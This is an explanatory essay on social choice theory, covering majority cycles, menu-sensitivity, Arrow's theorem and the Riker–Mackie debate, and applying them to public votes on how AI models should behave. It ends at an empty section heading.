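# Whether public decisions about AI behavior keep democratic authority when the result depends on the options offered

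## How the options offered can decide a public vote on AI behavior

Some companies that build AI systems ask members of the public how those systems should behave. Participants may answer a survey, vote on statements or rank possible responses. Whatever the format, the organizers have to supply a set of options, called a menu. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for example, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four prepared chatbot responses to each prompt they saw.

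The outcome of such an exercise depends on what the participants think and on the rule for counting their answers, and it can also depend on the menu of options they are offered. A result is menu-sensitive if the organizers could have changed it by adding or removing options while keeping the same participants and counting rule. This problem belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes, preferences or judgments into collective decisions. List's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, two eighteenth-century Frenchmen who defended rival ways of counting votes.

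Suppose an AI developer polls the public, adopts the winning option, and then learns that the same people would have chosen a different winner from another reasonable list. It is then unclear whether the developer can still present the first result as the public's decision, and whether users who dislike it have any reason to accept it.

### An invented poll with three different winners

The following example is invented. A developer wants to know what its assistant should do when a user asks a risky medical question, such as how far a person can safely exceed the dose on a painkiller's label. The assistant could answer fully (F), answer with warnings (W) or refuse (R). The participants fall into three groups of almost equal size:

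| Share of participants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | F | W | R |
| 33% | W | R | F |
| 33% | R | F | W |

Each of these rankings is reasonable. People in the largest group want information and would rather have it with warnings than not at all. Those who put W first care about caution, so they prefer a refusal to an answer without warnings. The R group would like the assistant to stay out of medicine, but they think warnings make a risky answer seem safer than it is, so if it must answer, they would rather it did so without them.

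If the developer offers just two of the options, the winner depends on which two. Between F and W, the 34% and the R group both prefer F, which wins by 67 to 33. Between W and R, the 34% and the W group both prefer W, which also wins by 67 to 33. Between R and F, the W group and the R group both prefer R, which wins by 66 to 34. A developer that ran only one of these polls would see a margin of about two to one and no sign that another pair would have produced a different winner.

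In this pattern, called a majority cycle, majorities prefer F to W, W to R and R to F, so every option loses to another. Condorcet discovered it, and it surprised people because each participant's ranking is orderly but the group's is not. The example therefore has no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that no other option beats in a head-to-head majority vote.

Offering all three options at once does not help much, because the result still depends on which options the developer lists. If each person votes for a first choice and the option with the most votes wins (plurality rule), F wins with 34%. If the developer had left W off the list, R would have beaten F by 66% to 34%, even though W had nowhere near majority support.

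Holding the two-option votes one after another is no better, because their order then determines the winner. If the developer starts with F against W, F advances and loses to R. If it starts with W against R, W advances and loses to F. If it starts with R against F, R advances and loses to W. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, the economist Kenneth Arrow came to defend the demand for an orderly collective ranking because he thought a group's choice should not depend on the path taken to reach it.

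### Menu-sensitivity without a cycle

A result can depend on the options offered even when there is no cycle, so a developer that tests for a cycle and finds none has not ruled out the problem. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, gives a clear case, extending an example from the political theorist Gerry Mackie. Nine people are going to a reception, five from a university's Business School and four from its Theology School. The caterer will serve only one drink, so the organizer asks everyone to rank the drinks and applies the Borda count.

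Under the Borda count, an option earns points from each voter according to its rank. Last place earns zero, second-to-last earns one, and so on up the ranking, and the option with the highest total wins. (Some authors start at one instead of zero, which adds the same amount to every total and changes nothing.) Dowding compares a menu of six drinks with a menu of ten:

| Menu | Five Business School voters | Four Theology School voters | Coffee | Beer |
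|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six drinks | beer, coffee, water, tea, milk, pop | coffee, water, tea, milk, pop, beer | 40 | 25 |
| Ten drinks | beer, wine, gin, whisky, vodka, coffee, water, tea, milk, pop | coffee, water, tea, milk, pop, beer, wine, gin, whisky, vodka | 56 | 61 |

With six drinks on the menu, coffee wins with 40 points to beer's 25. After the caterer adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka, beer wins with 61 points to coffee's 56, although the five Business School voters still prefer beer to coffee and the four theologians still prefer coffee to beer.

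The result reverses because the four new drinks widen the gap between beer and coffee only for the Business School voters. On the short menu, each of the five Business School voters ranks beer one place above coffee, which gives beer a 5-point advantage. Each theologian ranks coffee five places above beer, which gives coffee a 20-point advantage, so coffee leads by 15. On the long menu, the theologians put all the new drinks below beer, so their gap stays the same. The Business School voters put the new drinks between beer and coffee, so their gap grows to five places, which gives beer a 25-point advantage from them and an overall lead of 5.

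Five of the nine voters share a single ranking, so the majority's preferences match that ranking and contain no cycle, and beer is the Condorcet winner on both menus. The instability comes from the counting rule. Dowding points out that the Borda gap between two drinks depends as much on how many options lie between them as on how strongly voters feel. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence the gap. Dowding imagines an organizer who wants alcohol at the reception and so persuades the caterer to offer the longer list. The theologians could counter this by misreporting their rankings. If they put beer last and reverse the order of the other alcoholic drinks, coffee wins again by 56 to 45.

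A developer could avoid this particular reversal by always choosing the Condorcet winner when one exists. Beer would then win on either menu, but the theologians, who are all teetotal, would have nothing to drink. A result can stay the same however the list of options changes and still be a poor decision.

Adding a single option can flip a Borda result. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) gives an example with five voters, adapted here to an AI assistant. Suppose three people prefer an answer with warnings to a polite refusal, and two prefer the polite refusal. The answer with warnings wins by 3 points to 2. Now the organizers add a curt refusal, which all five people rank directly below the polite one. The polite refusal now wins with 7 points, against 6 for the answer with warnings and 2 for the curt refusal, even though the curt refusal could never have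 won itself. This matters for AI developers because their lists may well contain close variants of one response, and because rank-based counting is already in use. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) averaged each response's rank position across participants to get a crowd ranking, which orders responses just as a Borda count would.

Plurality rule is open to the opposite effect, where similar options take votes from each other. A small change to the invented medical poll shows this and produces the set of rankings that List uses to criticize plurality rule. Suppose the R group switches its second and third choices, so that it ranks R first, W second and F last. W now beats F by 66 to 34 and R by 67 to 33, so W is the Condorcet winner and there is no longer a cycle. F still wins a plurality vote on all three options with 34%, even though 66% of participants rank it last. If R is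 removed, W wins by 66 to 34. Holliday and Pacuit read the 2000 US presidential election in the same way, assuming that Al Gore would have won without Ralph Nader in the race.

### Why no counting rule removes the problem

These examples violate a standard called contraction consistency. If an option wins on some menu, it must also win on every smaller menu that contains it, as long as the participants' rankings stay fixed. The standard comes from the theory of individual choice, where it is hard to dispute. For example, it would be strange for a diner who picks fish from a menu of fish, chicken and lamb to switch to chicken on hearing that the lamb had run out.

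A voting rule cannot always satisfy contraction consistency unless it sometimes overrules the majority in a vote between two options. In the original medical poll, whichever of the three options the developer's rule selects can be made to lose by removing one of the others. F loses to R if W is removed, W loses to F if R is removed, and R loses to W if F is removed. Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, generalize the argument using three voters whose rankings form a cycle. Any method that treats all voters equally and all options equally must declare a three-way tie. Contraction consistency would then require both options to remain winners in every two-option vote, even though two of the three voters prefer one to the other. Holliday and colleagues conclude that the condition is unacceptable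 for voting methods of this kind.

Every method that meets these modest requirements will violate contraction consistency for some set of rankings, so it makes little sense to condemn a public-input exercise merely because its counting rule can do so. A critic needs to show that the particular result would have changed on another menu that someone might reasonably have offered.

Better voting rules can still reduce this problem. Holliday and colleagues also examine expansion consistency, the requirement that an option which wins on each of two menus must win on the combined menu. Some voting methods satisfy it, and even a weaker version rules out the kind of spoiler that Nader may have been. But Holliday and colleagues prove that methods with this protection must sometimes leave several options tied when other methods would name one winner. A developer that needs a single default behavior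 would then have to break the tie some other way, and its choice of tiebreaker would raise much the same questions as its choice of menu.

(Contraction consistency is easy to confuse with the independence condition in Arrow's theorem, which concerns changes in people's rankings while the menu stays the same.)

Changing the menu can also change what an option means to people, whereas the examples so far assume that everyone's ranking stays fixed. Dowding discusses a case, which Mackie took from Arrow, of a woman who ranks cold war above hot war and hot war above disarmament. If hot war becomes impossible, she prefers disarmament to cold war. Dowding argues that she only seems inconsistent, because disarmament is a different option in each case. It amounts to surrender when hot war is possible and means peace when it is not. The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*,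 went further and argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something beyond the choices themselves, such as the chooser's aims or values. A participant in the medical poll might likewise see a plain answer as reckless when an answer with warnings is available, and as merely helpful when the only alternative is a refusal. The collective result would then change with the menu because participants saw the options differently, not because of how their votes were counted.

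### What a menu-sensitive result might be worth

As a robustness check, a developer can re-run or recompute the decision with other reasonable menus to see whether the result changes. Removing an option is easy if participants ranked the whole list, since an analyst can delete it from every ballot and count again. This recount assumes that people would have ranked the remaining options the same way on the shorter list. Adding an option is harder because the organizers have to go back and ask participants to rank the new option.

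The implications of a failed check depend on which of three kinds of standing the developer wants the result to have. Legitimacy makes it permissible to impose a decision on people who disagree with it. Authority gives others a reason to comply with a decision whether or not they think it is right. Evidential weight is how strongly a result should change a decision-maker's beliefs about what people want or what is right. A result can have one of these without another. A careful opinion poll may have considerable evidential weight but no authority over anyone. If two people agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, the toss gives the loser a reason to comply, though it isn't evidence about what people want or what is right.

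Suppose the developer in the original medical poll offered all three options, counted first choices and adopted F, and a later check shows that R would have won without W on the list. One could conclude that the result has no authority, so "the public chose this" gives a user or a regulator no reason to go along with full answers to risky medical questions. One could instead give the result less weight. The developer would then treat it as weaker evidence than a stable result and look harder at other evidence before settling on F. Or one could conclude that the result keeps its full authority, because the participants had a fair vote on a reasonable menu and F won it, just as a candidate who benefits from a divided field still takes office.

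Much of the disagreement among these verdicts is about whether a vote is supposed to discover something. Some people believe in a popular will, something the people as a body want regardless of the procedure used to find it. To them, a result that changes with the options offered looks like an unreliable measurement of that will. People who regard voting as a fair way to settle a disagreement have less reason to worry about what other sets of options would have produced, since nobody voted on them.

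## Riker's argument that unstable results express no popular will

The American political scientist William Riker made the best-known argument against believing in a popular will. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he used theorems from social choice theory to argue that no one can learn what the people want from voting results. Mackie recalls in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009) that the book was close to orthodoxy in American political science, though he thinks its main claims are mistaken.

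Riker used "populism" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. As Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, reports, he reduced it to two propositions: what the people want as a body ought to be policy, and the people are free when their wishes are law. An AI developer accepts something like the first when it says that its assistant should behave as the public wants. Riker did not call this goal immoral. He thought populism failed "merely because it is empty", since nobody can carry out a will that does not exist. His argument runs as follows:

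1. If what the people want ought to be policy, there has to be something they want as a body, and voting has to reveal it.
2. No rule for counting votes is uniquely correct, and different rules can pick different winners from the same preferences.
3. Whoever has agenda control, the power to decide which options people vote on and in what order, can lead majority votes almost anywhere.
4. Strategic voting and agenda control leave no trace in the result.
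5. A voting result therefore has no meaning as the will of the people.

Riker argues against the idea of a popular will built out of people's preferences. Dowding points out that Riker's book opens with an older idea, in which the general will is the objectively correct common interest and citizens find it by voting only on what that interest is. Riker soon drops this idea without really attacking it. Preferences, in his sense, need not be selfish. A participant who ranks refusals first because she thinks they are best for society is expressing a preference, just as she would be if she were thinking of her own convenience.

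### Arrow's theorem and the search for a correct count

The claim that no counting rule is uniquely correct rests on a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce one collective ranking. The collective ranking may contain ties, but it has to compare every pair of options, and it has to be transitive: if it places F above W and W above R, it must also place F above R. He asked such a rule to meet four conditions:

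- Universal domain: the rule produces a collective ranking whatever combination of rankings people submit.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking places it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two against each other.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose every strict preference becomes the group's, whatever the others prefer.

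Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite group of two or more voters, any rule that meets the first three conditions has a dictator, so no rule meets all four.

Deciding each pair of options by majority vote meets all four conditions but does not always produce a transitive ranking, as the cycle in the medical poll shows. The Borda count always produces a transitive ranking but violates independence. In the earlier example with a curt refusal, the polite refusal beat the answer with warnings by 7 points to 6 because two of the five people ranked the answer with warnings last, below even the curt refusal. Suppose those two people now decide that the curt refusal is the worst. Nobody has changed their mind about the answer with warnings versus the polite refusal, but the answer with warnings now wins by 8 points to 7.

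Riker's conclusion requires a further step beyond the theorem. Since every rule has to give something up, people can reasonably disagree about which rule to use, and the rules they prefer may pick different winners. Dowding explains that testing the rules for accuracy can't settle this disagreement. Anyone running the test would need to know the correct result in advance, and the only way to get a collective result from individual rankings is to apply some rule.

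The rules can disagree completely. Mackie, in *Is democratic voting inaccurate?* (2003), cites an example by the political scientist Hannu Nurmi in which nine voters and five options produce five different winners under five voting rules. These rankings have that effect:

| Number of voters | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, E, D, C, B |
| 3 | B, C, E, D, A |
| 2 | C, D, E, B, A |

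A wins under plurality rule with four first choices. B beats A by 5 to 4 in a runoff between the top two. C is the Condorcet winner. E wins the Borda count with 22 points to C's 21. D can win under approval voting, which lets people approve as many options as they like. D gets six approvals, and no other option gets more than four, if the group of four approves its top three, the group of three approves only B, and the group of two approves its top two.

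### Why consistency across menus concentrates power

A developer might decide that it does not need a collective ranking, as long as its choices from different menus are consistent. The economist Charles Plott proposed one such standard, path independence, in 1973. If the developer divides a menu into parts, chooses from each part, and then chooses among the winners, the result must match its choice from the whole menu, however the menu was divided. Majority voting on the medical poll fails this test because the winner depends on which pair of options is voted on first.

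Path independence rules out cycles. Suppose a rule picks x over y and y over z. If the rule starts with y and z, y advances and loses to x, so x wins. If it starts with x and y, x advances and faces z. The winner has to be the same in both orders, so x must beat z.

Path independence is close enough to requiring a transitive ranking that it brings back most of Arrow's result. If a path-independent rule also satisfies universal domain and, for choices between pairs, the Pareto principle and independence, then with three or more options there must be an oligarchy. An option wins against another if all the oligarchs prefer it, and any single oligarch can stop an option from winning outright against one that she prefers. If the rule must also always name exactly one winner, the oligarchy has only one member, a dictator. Douglas Blair, Georges Bordes, Jerry Kelly and Kotaro Suzumura extended this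 work in *Impossibility Theorems without Collective Rationality* (1976), which replaced Arrow's collective ranking with conditions on how choices from different menus relate.

An oligarchy can include every participant. A developer could give each of them a veto, so that an option drops out only when everyone prefers some other option to it. That rule is path independent and treats people equally, but it rarely decides anything. In the medical poll it would produce a three-way tie. A developer that wants consistency across all menus therefore has to accept frequent ties or give a few people most of the power, unless it relaxes one of the other conditions. This supports Riker's argument, because a cleverer counting rule will not remove menu-sensitivity.

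### How an agenda can lead a majority almost anywhere

In the 1970s, Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield studied how far a group's decisions can drift from what its members want when the options vary along several dimensions at once. Arrow's theorem does not establish how far this drift can go.

An invented example shows how the drift happens. Three participants are setting an assistant's policy on medical questions. They rate policies on two scales from 0 to 200, one for how much detail the assistant gives and one for how strongly it warns the user. Ana's ideal is 100 for detail and 100 for warnings. Ben's is 160 and 100, and Chloe's is 100 and 160. Each of them prefers whichever policy lies closer to his or her ideal. The organizer starts from a compromise and puts one new proposal at a time against the current policy:

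| Policy (detail, warnings) | Distance from Ana's ideal | Distance from Ben's ideal | Distance from Chloe's ideal | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 120, 120 | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | |
| First proposal: 139, 139 | 55.2 | 44.3 | 44.3 | Ben and Chloe |
| Second proposal: 139, 62 | 54.5 | 43.4 | 105.5 | Ana and Ben |
| Third proposal: 197, 121 | 99.2 | 42.5 | 104.5 | Ben and Chloe |
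| Fourth proposal: 4, 121 | 98.3 | 157.4 | 103.6 | Ana and Chloe |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one. After four votes the assistant gives almost no medical detail, although none of the three people wanted less than 100. All three prefer the policy they started with. Each step makes two people slightly better off and can make the third much worse off, and the organizer changes who loses.

McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other if voters judge options by their distance from the policy they most prefer, the options vary along two or more dimensions, and there is no Condorcet winner. He later extended the result to other kinds of preferences, and Schofield proved related theorems for cases with enough dimensions.

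The condition that there be no Condorcet winner is usually easy to meet. Ingham describes voters who like compromises, meaning that anyone who finds option A at least as good as option B prefers a mixture of the two to B. When options vary on a single dimension, such as a tax rate, such preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner, the median voter's ideal point. With more dimensions, a Condorcet winner almost never exists, and where one does, a tiny change in people's preferences can remove it. Ingham explains this by comparing it to trade. Two people who care about different dimensions can each give way on the one that matters less to them, so for nearly any policy some majority can find a change that all its members like.

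These theorems describe what people prefer, not how they will behave. Ingham stresses that a cycle in preferences differs from a group that keeps changing its policy, and that critics often confuse the two. The organizer in the example needs to know what Ana, Ben and Chloe want, and needs them to vote in each round without thinking about the next. If Ben foresaw the agenda's outcome, he would vote against the third proposal.

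Somebody has to choose the short menu of options in a public-input exercise from a continuous space of possible responses. Responses to a medical question, for example, can differ in detail, tone, warnings and much else. Participants then choose from the menu rather than voting in a chain through that space. But a developer could accidentally hold the kind of chained votes that McKelvey studied if it asked users at each release whether they preferred the new version to the current one and kept whichever won.

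Politicians can also control the agenda by adding a dimension to the decision. Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for this kind of maneuver, which Dowding describes as breaking up an existing coalition by making a new issue prominent.

### Why the result does not reveal manipulation

Riker argues that populists who accept that no voting rule is uniquely correct still cannot pick one and call its winner the popular will. His reason is that people may not have voted sincerely, and the result will not show whether they did.

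In the medical poll, for example, suppose the developer first holds a vote between full answers and answers with warnings, and then puts the winner against refusals. If everyone votes sincerely, full answers win the first round and refusals win the second. That is the worst outcome for the 34% who like full answers best. They can avoid it by voting for warnings in the first round. Warnings then win the first round and beat refusals in the second, both by 67 to 33.

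The developer would see the same numbers if those 34% really did like warnings best and full answers second. Warnings would then be the Condorcet winner. But the actual preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Mackie, in *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics*, works through the same maneuver with three voters and adds that people may not notice a cycle unless they vote on every pair of options.

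Nearly every voting rule gives someone a reason to misreport their preferences in some situation. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in the 1970s for any rule that always names a single winner, allows at least three possible winners and has no dictator. Dowding mentions that voters have no reason to lie if the result is decided by drawing one ballot at random, but a developer using that rule would base its policy on the opinion of one randomly chosen person.

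Riker concluded that unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless "because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones". The economist Bryan Caplan quotes this line in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, a post on the blog Bet On It, and objects that Riker treats a hypothetical possibility as a fact. Mackie identifies the error more precisely, arguing that although manipulation could go undetected in any one vote, it does not follow that it could go undetected in all votes taken together. Dowding compares the mistake to that of a man who fails to catch what his wife has just said and decides that he can never know what she says.

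Mackie also sees a tension in Riker's position. To manipulate an agenda, the organizer needs a good idea of what voters prefer, and Riker claims that nobody can know that. Dowding reports this point but thinks Mackie is too quick to set aside one well-documented case, in which Plott and Michael Levine steered a flying club's decision about which plane to buy. For him, the case shows how much depends on one side having better information. An AI developer may well have that advantage, because it can run a pilot survey to learn how opinions divide before it chooses the final options, while participants see only those options.

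### What Riker meant by "arbitrary"

Riker makes a different argument against each of two forms of populism, which Dowding calls strong and weak. Against the strong form, he argues from Arrow's theorem that no correct representation of the people's preferences exists for a vote to find, even if everybody votes honestly. Against the weak form, he argues that even after a group has settled on a counting rule, nobody can know whether a particular result reflects its members' sincere preferences, because somebody may have manipulated it.

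Riker called voting results arbitrary on both grounds. Dowding explains that an arbitrary result in Riker's sense may be perfectly predictable, but it cannot reflect the true structure of people's preferences because no single such structure exists. In the medical poll, anyone who knows the rankings, the menu and the counting rule can work out the winner in advance. The winner is still arbitrary because an equally good menu or rule would have produced a different one.

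The strong claim is a matter of logic, but it covers less than Riker suggested. Arrow proved that no rule works for every possible combination of rankings, but the usual rules still agree on many combinations. If 90% of participants had ranked answers with warnings first, then plurality rule, the Borda count and head-to-head majority votes would all have picked that option, and removing either of the others would have changed nothing. It would be odd to say that those participants had no collective preference. To show that results are arbitrary in general, Riker would have to show that troublesome combinations are common, which Mackie denies.

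The weak claim is about what anyone can know, so better evidence can weaken it. If a developer publishes the options it offered, its reasons for choosing them and the full set of rankings, outsiders can look for manipulation.

Dowding still thinks Riker's main point holds. Actual votes often avoid cycles because the options have already been narrowed to the few candidates who chose to stand and had the money or party support to do so. A cycle is impossible with only two options. Dowding argues that this supports Riker, because the vote then shows only which of the remaining options people prefer, not what they would have chosen from all possible options. The two-to-one margins in the medical poll also came from a menu that had already been narrowed.

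### The power to remove officials

Riker still thought elections were useful. He defended a view he called liberalism, which requires only that voters be able to remove officials from office. Elections provide what he called "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". According to Dowding, Riker saw oppression and inefficiency as the two dangers to people's liberty and thought officials who might lose office would be less likely to cause either. Elections can have this effect even if nobody interprets the result as the people's will.

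Riker also relied on constitutional limits that a vote could not easily override. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he calls the limits inherited from the eighteenth century the main defense against populist excesses.

Mackie thinks this fallback fails. In *Plebiscitarianism against democracy* (2003), a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, he argues that if voting is as arbitrary as Riker says, Riker's liberalism amounts to removing officials at random. He adds that Riker cannot explain why removal is valuable without appealing to a popular will or a public good, the ideas Riker set out to reject.

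Dowding defends Riker against the charge of randomness. Voters may sometimes throw out a good official and keep a bad one, but officials have a reason to behave well as long as performing badly is positively correlated with losing office. An official facing shifting coalitions still has to please some voters, and corrupt politicians will try to act like honest ones if voters can tell the difference.

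Ingham points out that if Riker's condition requires only that removal be possible, an election could satisfy it even if the incumbent stays in office unless a challenger wins a majority of the votes and a hundred fair dice all come up six. Even when a majority votes for a challenger, the chance of removal is 1 in 6<sup>100</sup>, and no sensible official would change a policy because of it. The example also exposes a gap in Dowding's reply. Under the dice rule, a bad official is slightly more likely to lose office than a good one, so the correlation between bad performance and removal is positive, but it also has to be strong enough to affect what officials do.

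Ingham then repairs the theory by requiring that any majority be able to guarantee an official's removal if its members act together. The dice rule fails this test, but a regime he calls "class rule" passes it. Under class rule, anyone may run for office, but only members of a privileged class do, and they all share a view of good policy that everyone outside the class rejects. They want office only to carry out that policy. Voters can dismiss any of them, but the replacement will do the same things. Under Riker's theory, nothing about this regime is undemocratic, however unpopular its policies become.

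Dowding's correlation does not help here either, because losing office does not punish people who do not mind losing it and whose successors will continue their work. To explain what is wrong with class rule, Riker would have to say that its policies are not the ones the citizens want, and he cannot say this without contradicting his own argument.

Riker's fallback therefore works best against failures that almost everyone recognizes, such as theft and persecution. People can agree that an official took bribes without any method for combining their views on tax policy. The fallback helps much less with questions on which reasonable people disagree, including most questions about how an AI assistant should behave.

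### What follows for an AI that "reflects what the public wants"

A developer that says its assistant reflects what the public wants makes a populist claim in Riker's sense. In the medical poll, the developer could make this claim about any of the three options, depending on which two it offered. Riker would conclude that there is no popular will for the assistant to reflect. This seems right for the original poll, where the rankings form a cycle and the groups are almost equal in size.

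The developer can still make the more modest claim that 67% of participants preferred full answers to answers with warnings when offered those two options. This claim leaves open what would have happened with a third option. Dowding similarly thinks that voting in general reveals people's preferences among the alternatives on offer, under the conditions in which they vote.

Riker's worry about strategic voting applies less to a large survey than to a legislature, because survey participants seldom know how the others will answer and have little opportunity to coordinate. When there are only two options and a single vote, nobody can gain by misreporting their preference. His worry about agenda control applies more, because the organization that writes the options often has a stake in the result. A legislator who dislikes an agenda can sometimes propose an amendment, but a survey participant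 usually has to rank the options given.

The greater difficulty is that participants whom a developer asks once about AI behavior lack even Riker's fallback, the random and perverse veto that voters have when they can remove officials. These participants did not elect the company's executives, cannot vote them out if the assistant turns out badly, and may never hear from the company again.

Riker disliked exercises of this kind in any case. Ingham reports that he opposed a proposal for citizen juries to instruct members of Congress, and worried about plebiscites in which people would listen to a debate and vote by pushing a button. Ingham thinks Riker had this backwards, because if there is no popular will, citizens who vote directly on laws still control what becomes law, whereas those who just elect representatives control it only if the representatives respond to what they want. He compares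 the second group to a taxi passenger, who controls the destination only if the driver goes where the passenger asks. A passenger with no consistent wishes about where to go has no such control, but a driver with equally inconsistent wishes would still be steering the car.

Most public-input exercises do not bind the developer to adopt the result, so participants' votes do not set the policy. Participants influence it only if the developer responds to what they want, and if Riker is right, "what they want" may have no meaning for the group as a whole. A binding vote would avoid this problem by giving participants direct control over the choice, though only among the options offered.

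The developer might reply that dissatisfied users can switch to another assistant, which is a little like removing an official. This could restrain the developer somewhat, but only customers can do it, and they may not be the participants or the other people the assistant affects. Switching also fails as a check if competing assistants all behave alike, much as the vote fails under class rule. Sales don't reveal a popular will that surveys miss, either. Dowding observes that someone who buys beer instead of champagne shows only that he prefers beer given the prices and his budget.

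A developer could come closer to Riker's veto by asking the public at regular intervals whether to keep a default behavior, and committing to withdraw any default that a majority rejects. It could also follow Riker's other advice and exempt some matters from voting. Dowding favors this for the teetotal theologians in his drinks example. He would give them a right to something they can drink, whatever the result of the vote.

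## The reply that instability is rare

Riker's argument matters in practice only if troublesome combinations of preferences are common. Mackie (2003) argues in *Democracy Defended* that they are not. He accepts that majority preferences can cycle and that organizers can manipulate votes, but he thinks these problems are too rare, too harmless or too easy to fix to discredit democratic voting.

According to *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014), Riker thought cycles were almost universal but hard to detect, because researchers seldom know people's full rankings. He drew on theoretical calculations that assumed an "impartial culture", in which every possible ranking is equally likely. Under that assumption, a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of options grows.

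Mackie objects that an impartial culture is the assumption most favorable to cycles. He argues that people's rankings will tend to resemble one another because people live in the same world and have much the same nature. Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, likewise warns that even small departures from an impartial culture can greatly change the results.

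Suppose 52% of a population prefers answers with warnings to full answers. If a developer asks five people at random, there is a 46% chance that most of them will prefer full answers. If it asks 10,000, the chance falls to about 1 in 30,000. So if a population leans even slightly toward one overall order of the options, a large vote will almost certainly reproduce that order and contain no cycle. In an impartial culture, every pair splits 50–50, so there is no lean to reproduce. But a larger vote removes only cycles that arise by chance. If majority preferences in the population itself form a cycle, as in the medical poll, asking more people makes the vote more likely to show it.

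### Riker's account of the Civil War

Riker also relied on historical cases, most famously the American Civil War. In his account, Abraham Lincoln broke the Democratic Party's dominance by putting slavery on the political agenda. This was large-scale heresthetic, using a new issue to split an old coalition. If Riker was right, the war resulted from an arbitrary change in which issue was prominent.

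Mackie re-examined this case and every other serious example of cycling he could find. He concluded that almost all the factual claims were wrong and that none of the cases should worry a believer in democracy. The Civil War example looks weak even if Lincoln did what Riker described. Slavery mattered whether or not politicians talked about it, and a coalition that held together only while nobody raised the subject was hardly a better reflection of what voters wanted. A split coalition also doesn't prove that majority preferences formed a cycle. To show that, Riker needed to know how voters ranked all four main candidates in 1860, but their ballots recorded only one choice.

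Mackie is similarly skeptical about agenda control. If voters are sincere and one option beats each of the others one-on-one, it will win a series of two-way votes in any order, so an organizer has little to exploit unless there is a cycle. He thinks equal access to the agenda would remove much of the remaining danger, but participants in a developer's survey rarely have it. Plott and Levine steered a flying club's decision, which shows that manipulation can succeed, but one club is weak evidence for Riker's claim about democracy in general.

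### How often majorities cycle

Michel Regenwetter and colleagues looked for cycles in mass electorates in *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006). They used a statistical model to estimate which options majorities preferred, and Ingham reports that they found no conclusive evidence of a cycle in the real preference distributions they examined. This does not show that there were no cycles, but later work had a similar result. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) analyzed 253 election surveys from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a majority cycle in any of them.

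Ranked ballots give more direct evidence because voters order the candidates themselves. Grofman and Scott Feld studied 36 such elections, and every one had a Condorcet winner. In two-thirds of them, the majority's preferences ranked all the candidates without a cycle. In the worst case, only 2% of the possible groups of three candidates formed a cycle. Grofman suggests that many voters distinguish among a few candidates and treat the rest as tied for last, which makes the collective order depend mostly on how many voters approve of each candidate.

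Scottish local elections fill several seats at once, so the equivalent of a Condorcet winner is a group of candidates, one for each seat, who each beat everyone outside the group. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) reports that only 18 of 1,079 elections lacked such a group.

Cycles are more common in other settings. Kurrild-Klitgaard describes a survey in which Adrian Van Deemen gathered 265 collective choices from many studies and found a cycle in about 9% to 10% of them. Van Deemen thought this was too many to dismiss but far fewer than Riker had claimed. Another study found probable cycles in 4 of 97 selections of Danish mayors. Researchers may be more likely to write up a decision if they suspect a cycle, which could inflate Van Deemen's figure. The figure could also be too low, because few of his studies covered small groups such as committees and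 cabinets, where accidental cycles are more likely.

The 2009 Romanian presidential election is one of the better examples of a possible cycle in a mass electorate. Traian Băsescu beat Mircea Geoană in the runoff by less than one percentage point. Polls during the campaign suggested that Crin Antonescu would have beaten Băsescu, and that Geoană would have beaten Antonescu. Warren Smith analyzed the polls and put the probability of at least one cycle above 99%. However, the polls were taken at different times, so shifts of opinion during the campaign could have contributed to the pattern.

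How often one option beats every other seems to depend heavily on the type of choice. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) assembled rankings from politics, sport and elsewhere. One option beat every other in 86% of them, but in only 37% of the rankings of cities. In another 28% of the city rankings, some option was unbeaten but tied with at least one rival. In the remaining third or so, every option lost to at least one other. A developer therefore can't assume that findings from national elections will hold for its own question.

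### How often counting rules disagree

Mackie also argues that the common voting rules mostly give the same results when applied to real preferences, and that examples in which five rules produce five different winners are contrived. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports a case from AI research that supports him, in which the Borda count and four other methods ranked five versions of a language model in the same order.

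Kurrild-Klitgaard describes simulations by Nicholas Miller that drew on surveys from English general elections between 1992 and 2010. Plurality rule failed to elect the Condorcet winner in roughly a quarter of the cases. The alternative vote and the Coombs rule, which use voters' full rankings, elected it in close to 100%. Both rules eliminate candidates one at a time. The alternative vote drops the candidate with the fewest first places, and the Coombs rule drops the one with the most last places.

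If another option would beat the plurality winner head to head, cutting the menu to those two options changes the result. So in about a quarter of Miller's cases the plurality winner depended on the menu, even though almost none of them contained a cycle at the top. Evidence that cycles are rare therefore supports a developer's results much better if the developer looks for a Condorcet winner than if it counts first choices.

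The result can also depend on the counting rule when experts vote. Kurrild-Klitgaard recalls a case Riker used, in which scientists ranked possible trajectories for a 1977 mission to Jupiter and Saturn. One set of trajectories won under two counting methods, another won under two others, and a third would have won under plurality voting.

### Stable policies and cyclical preferences

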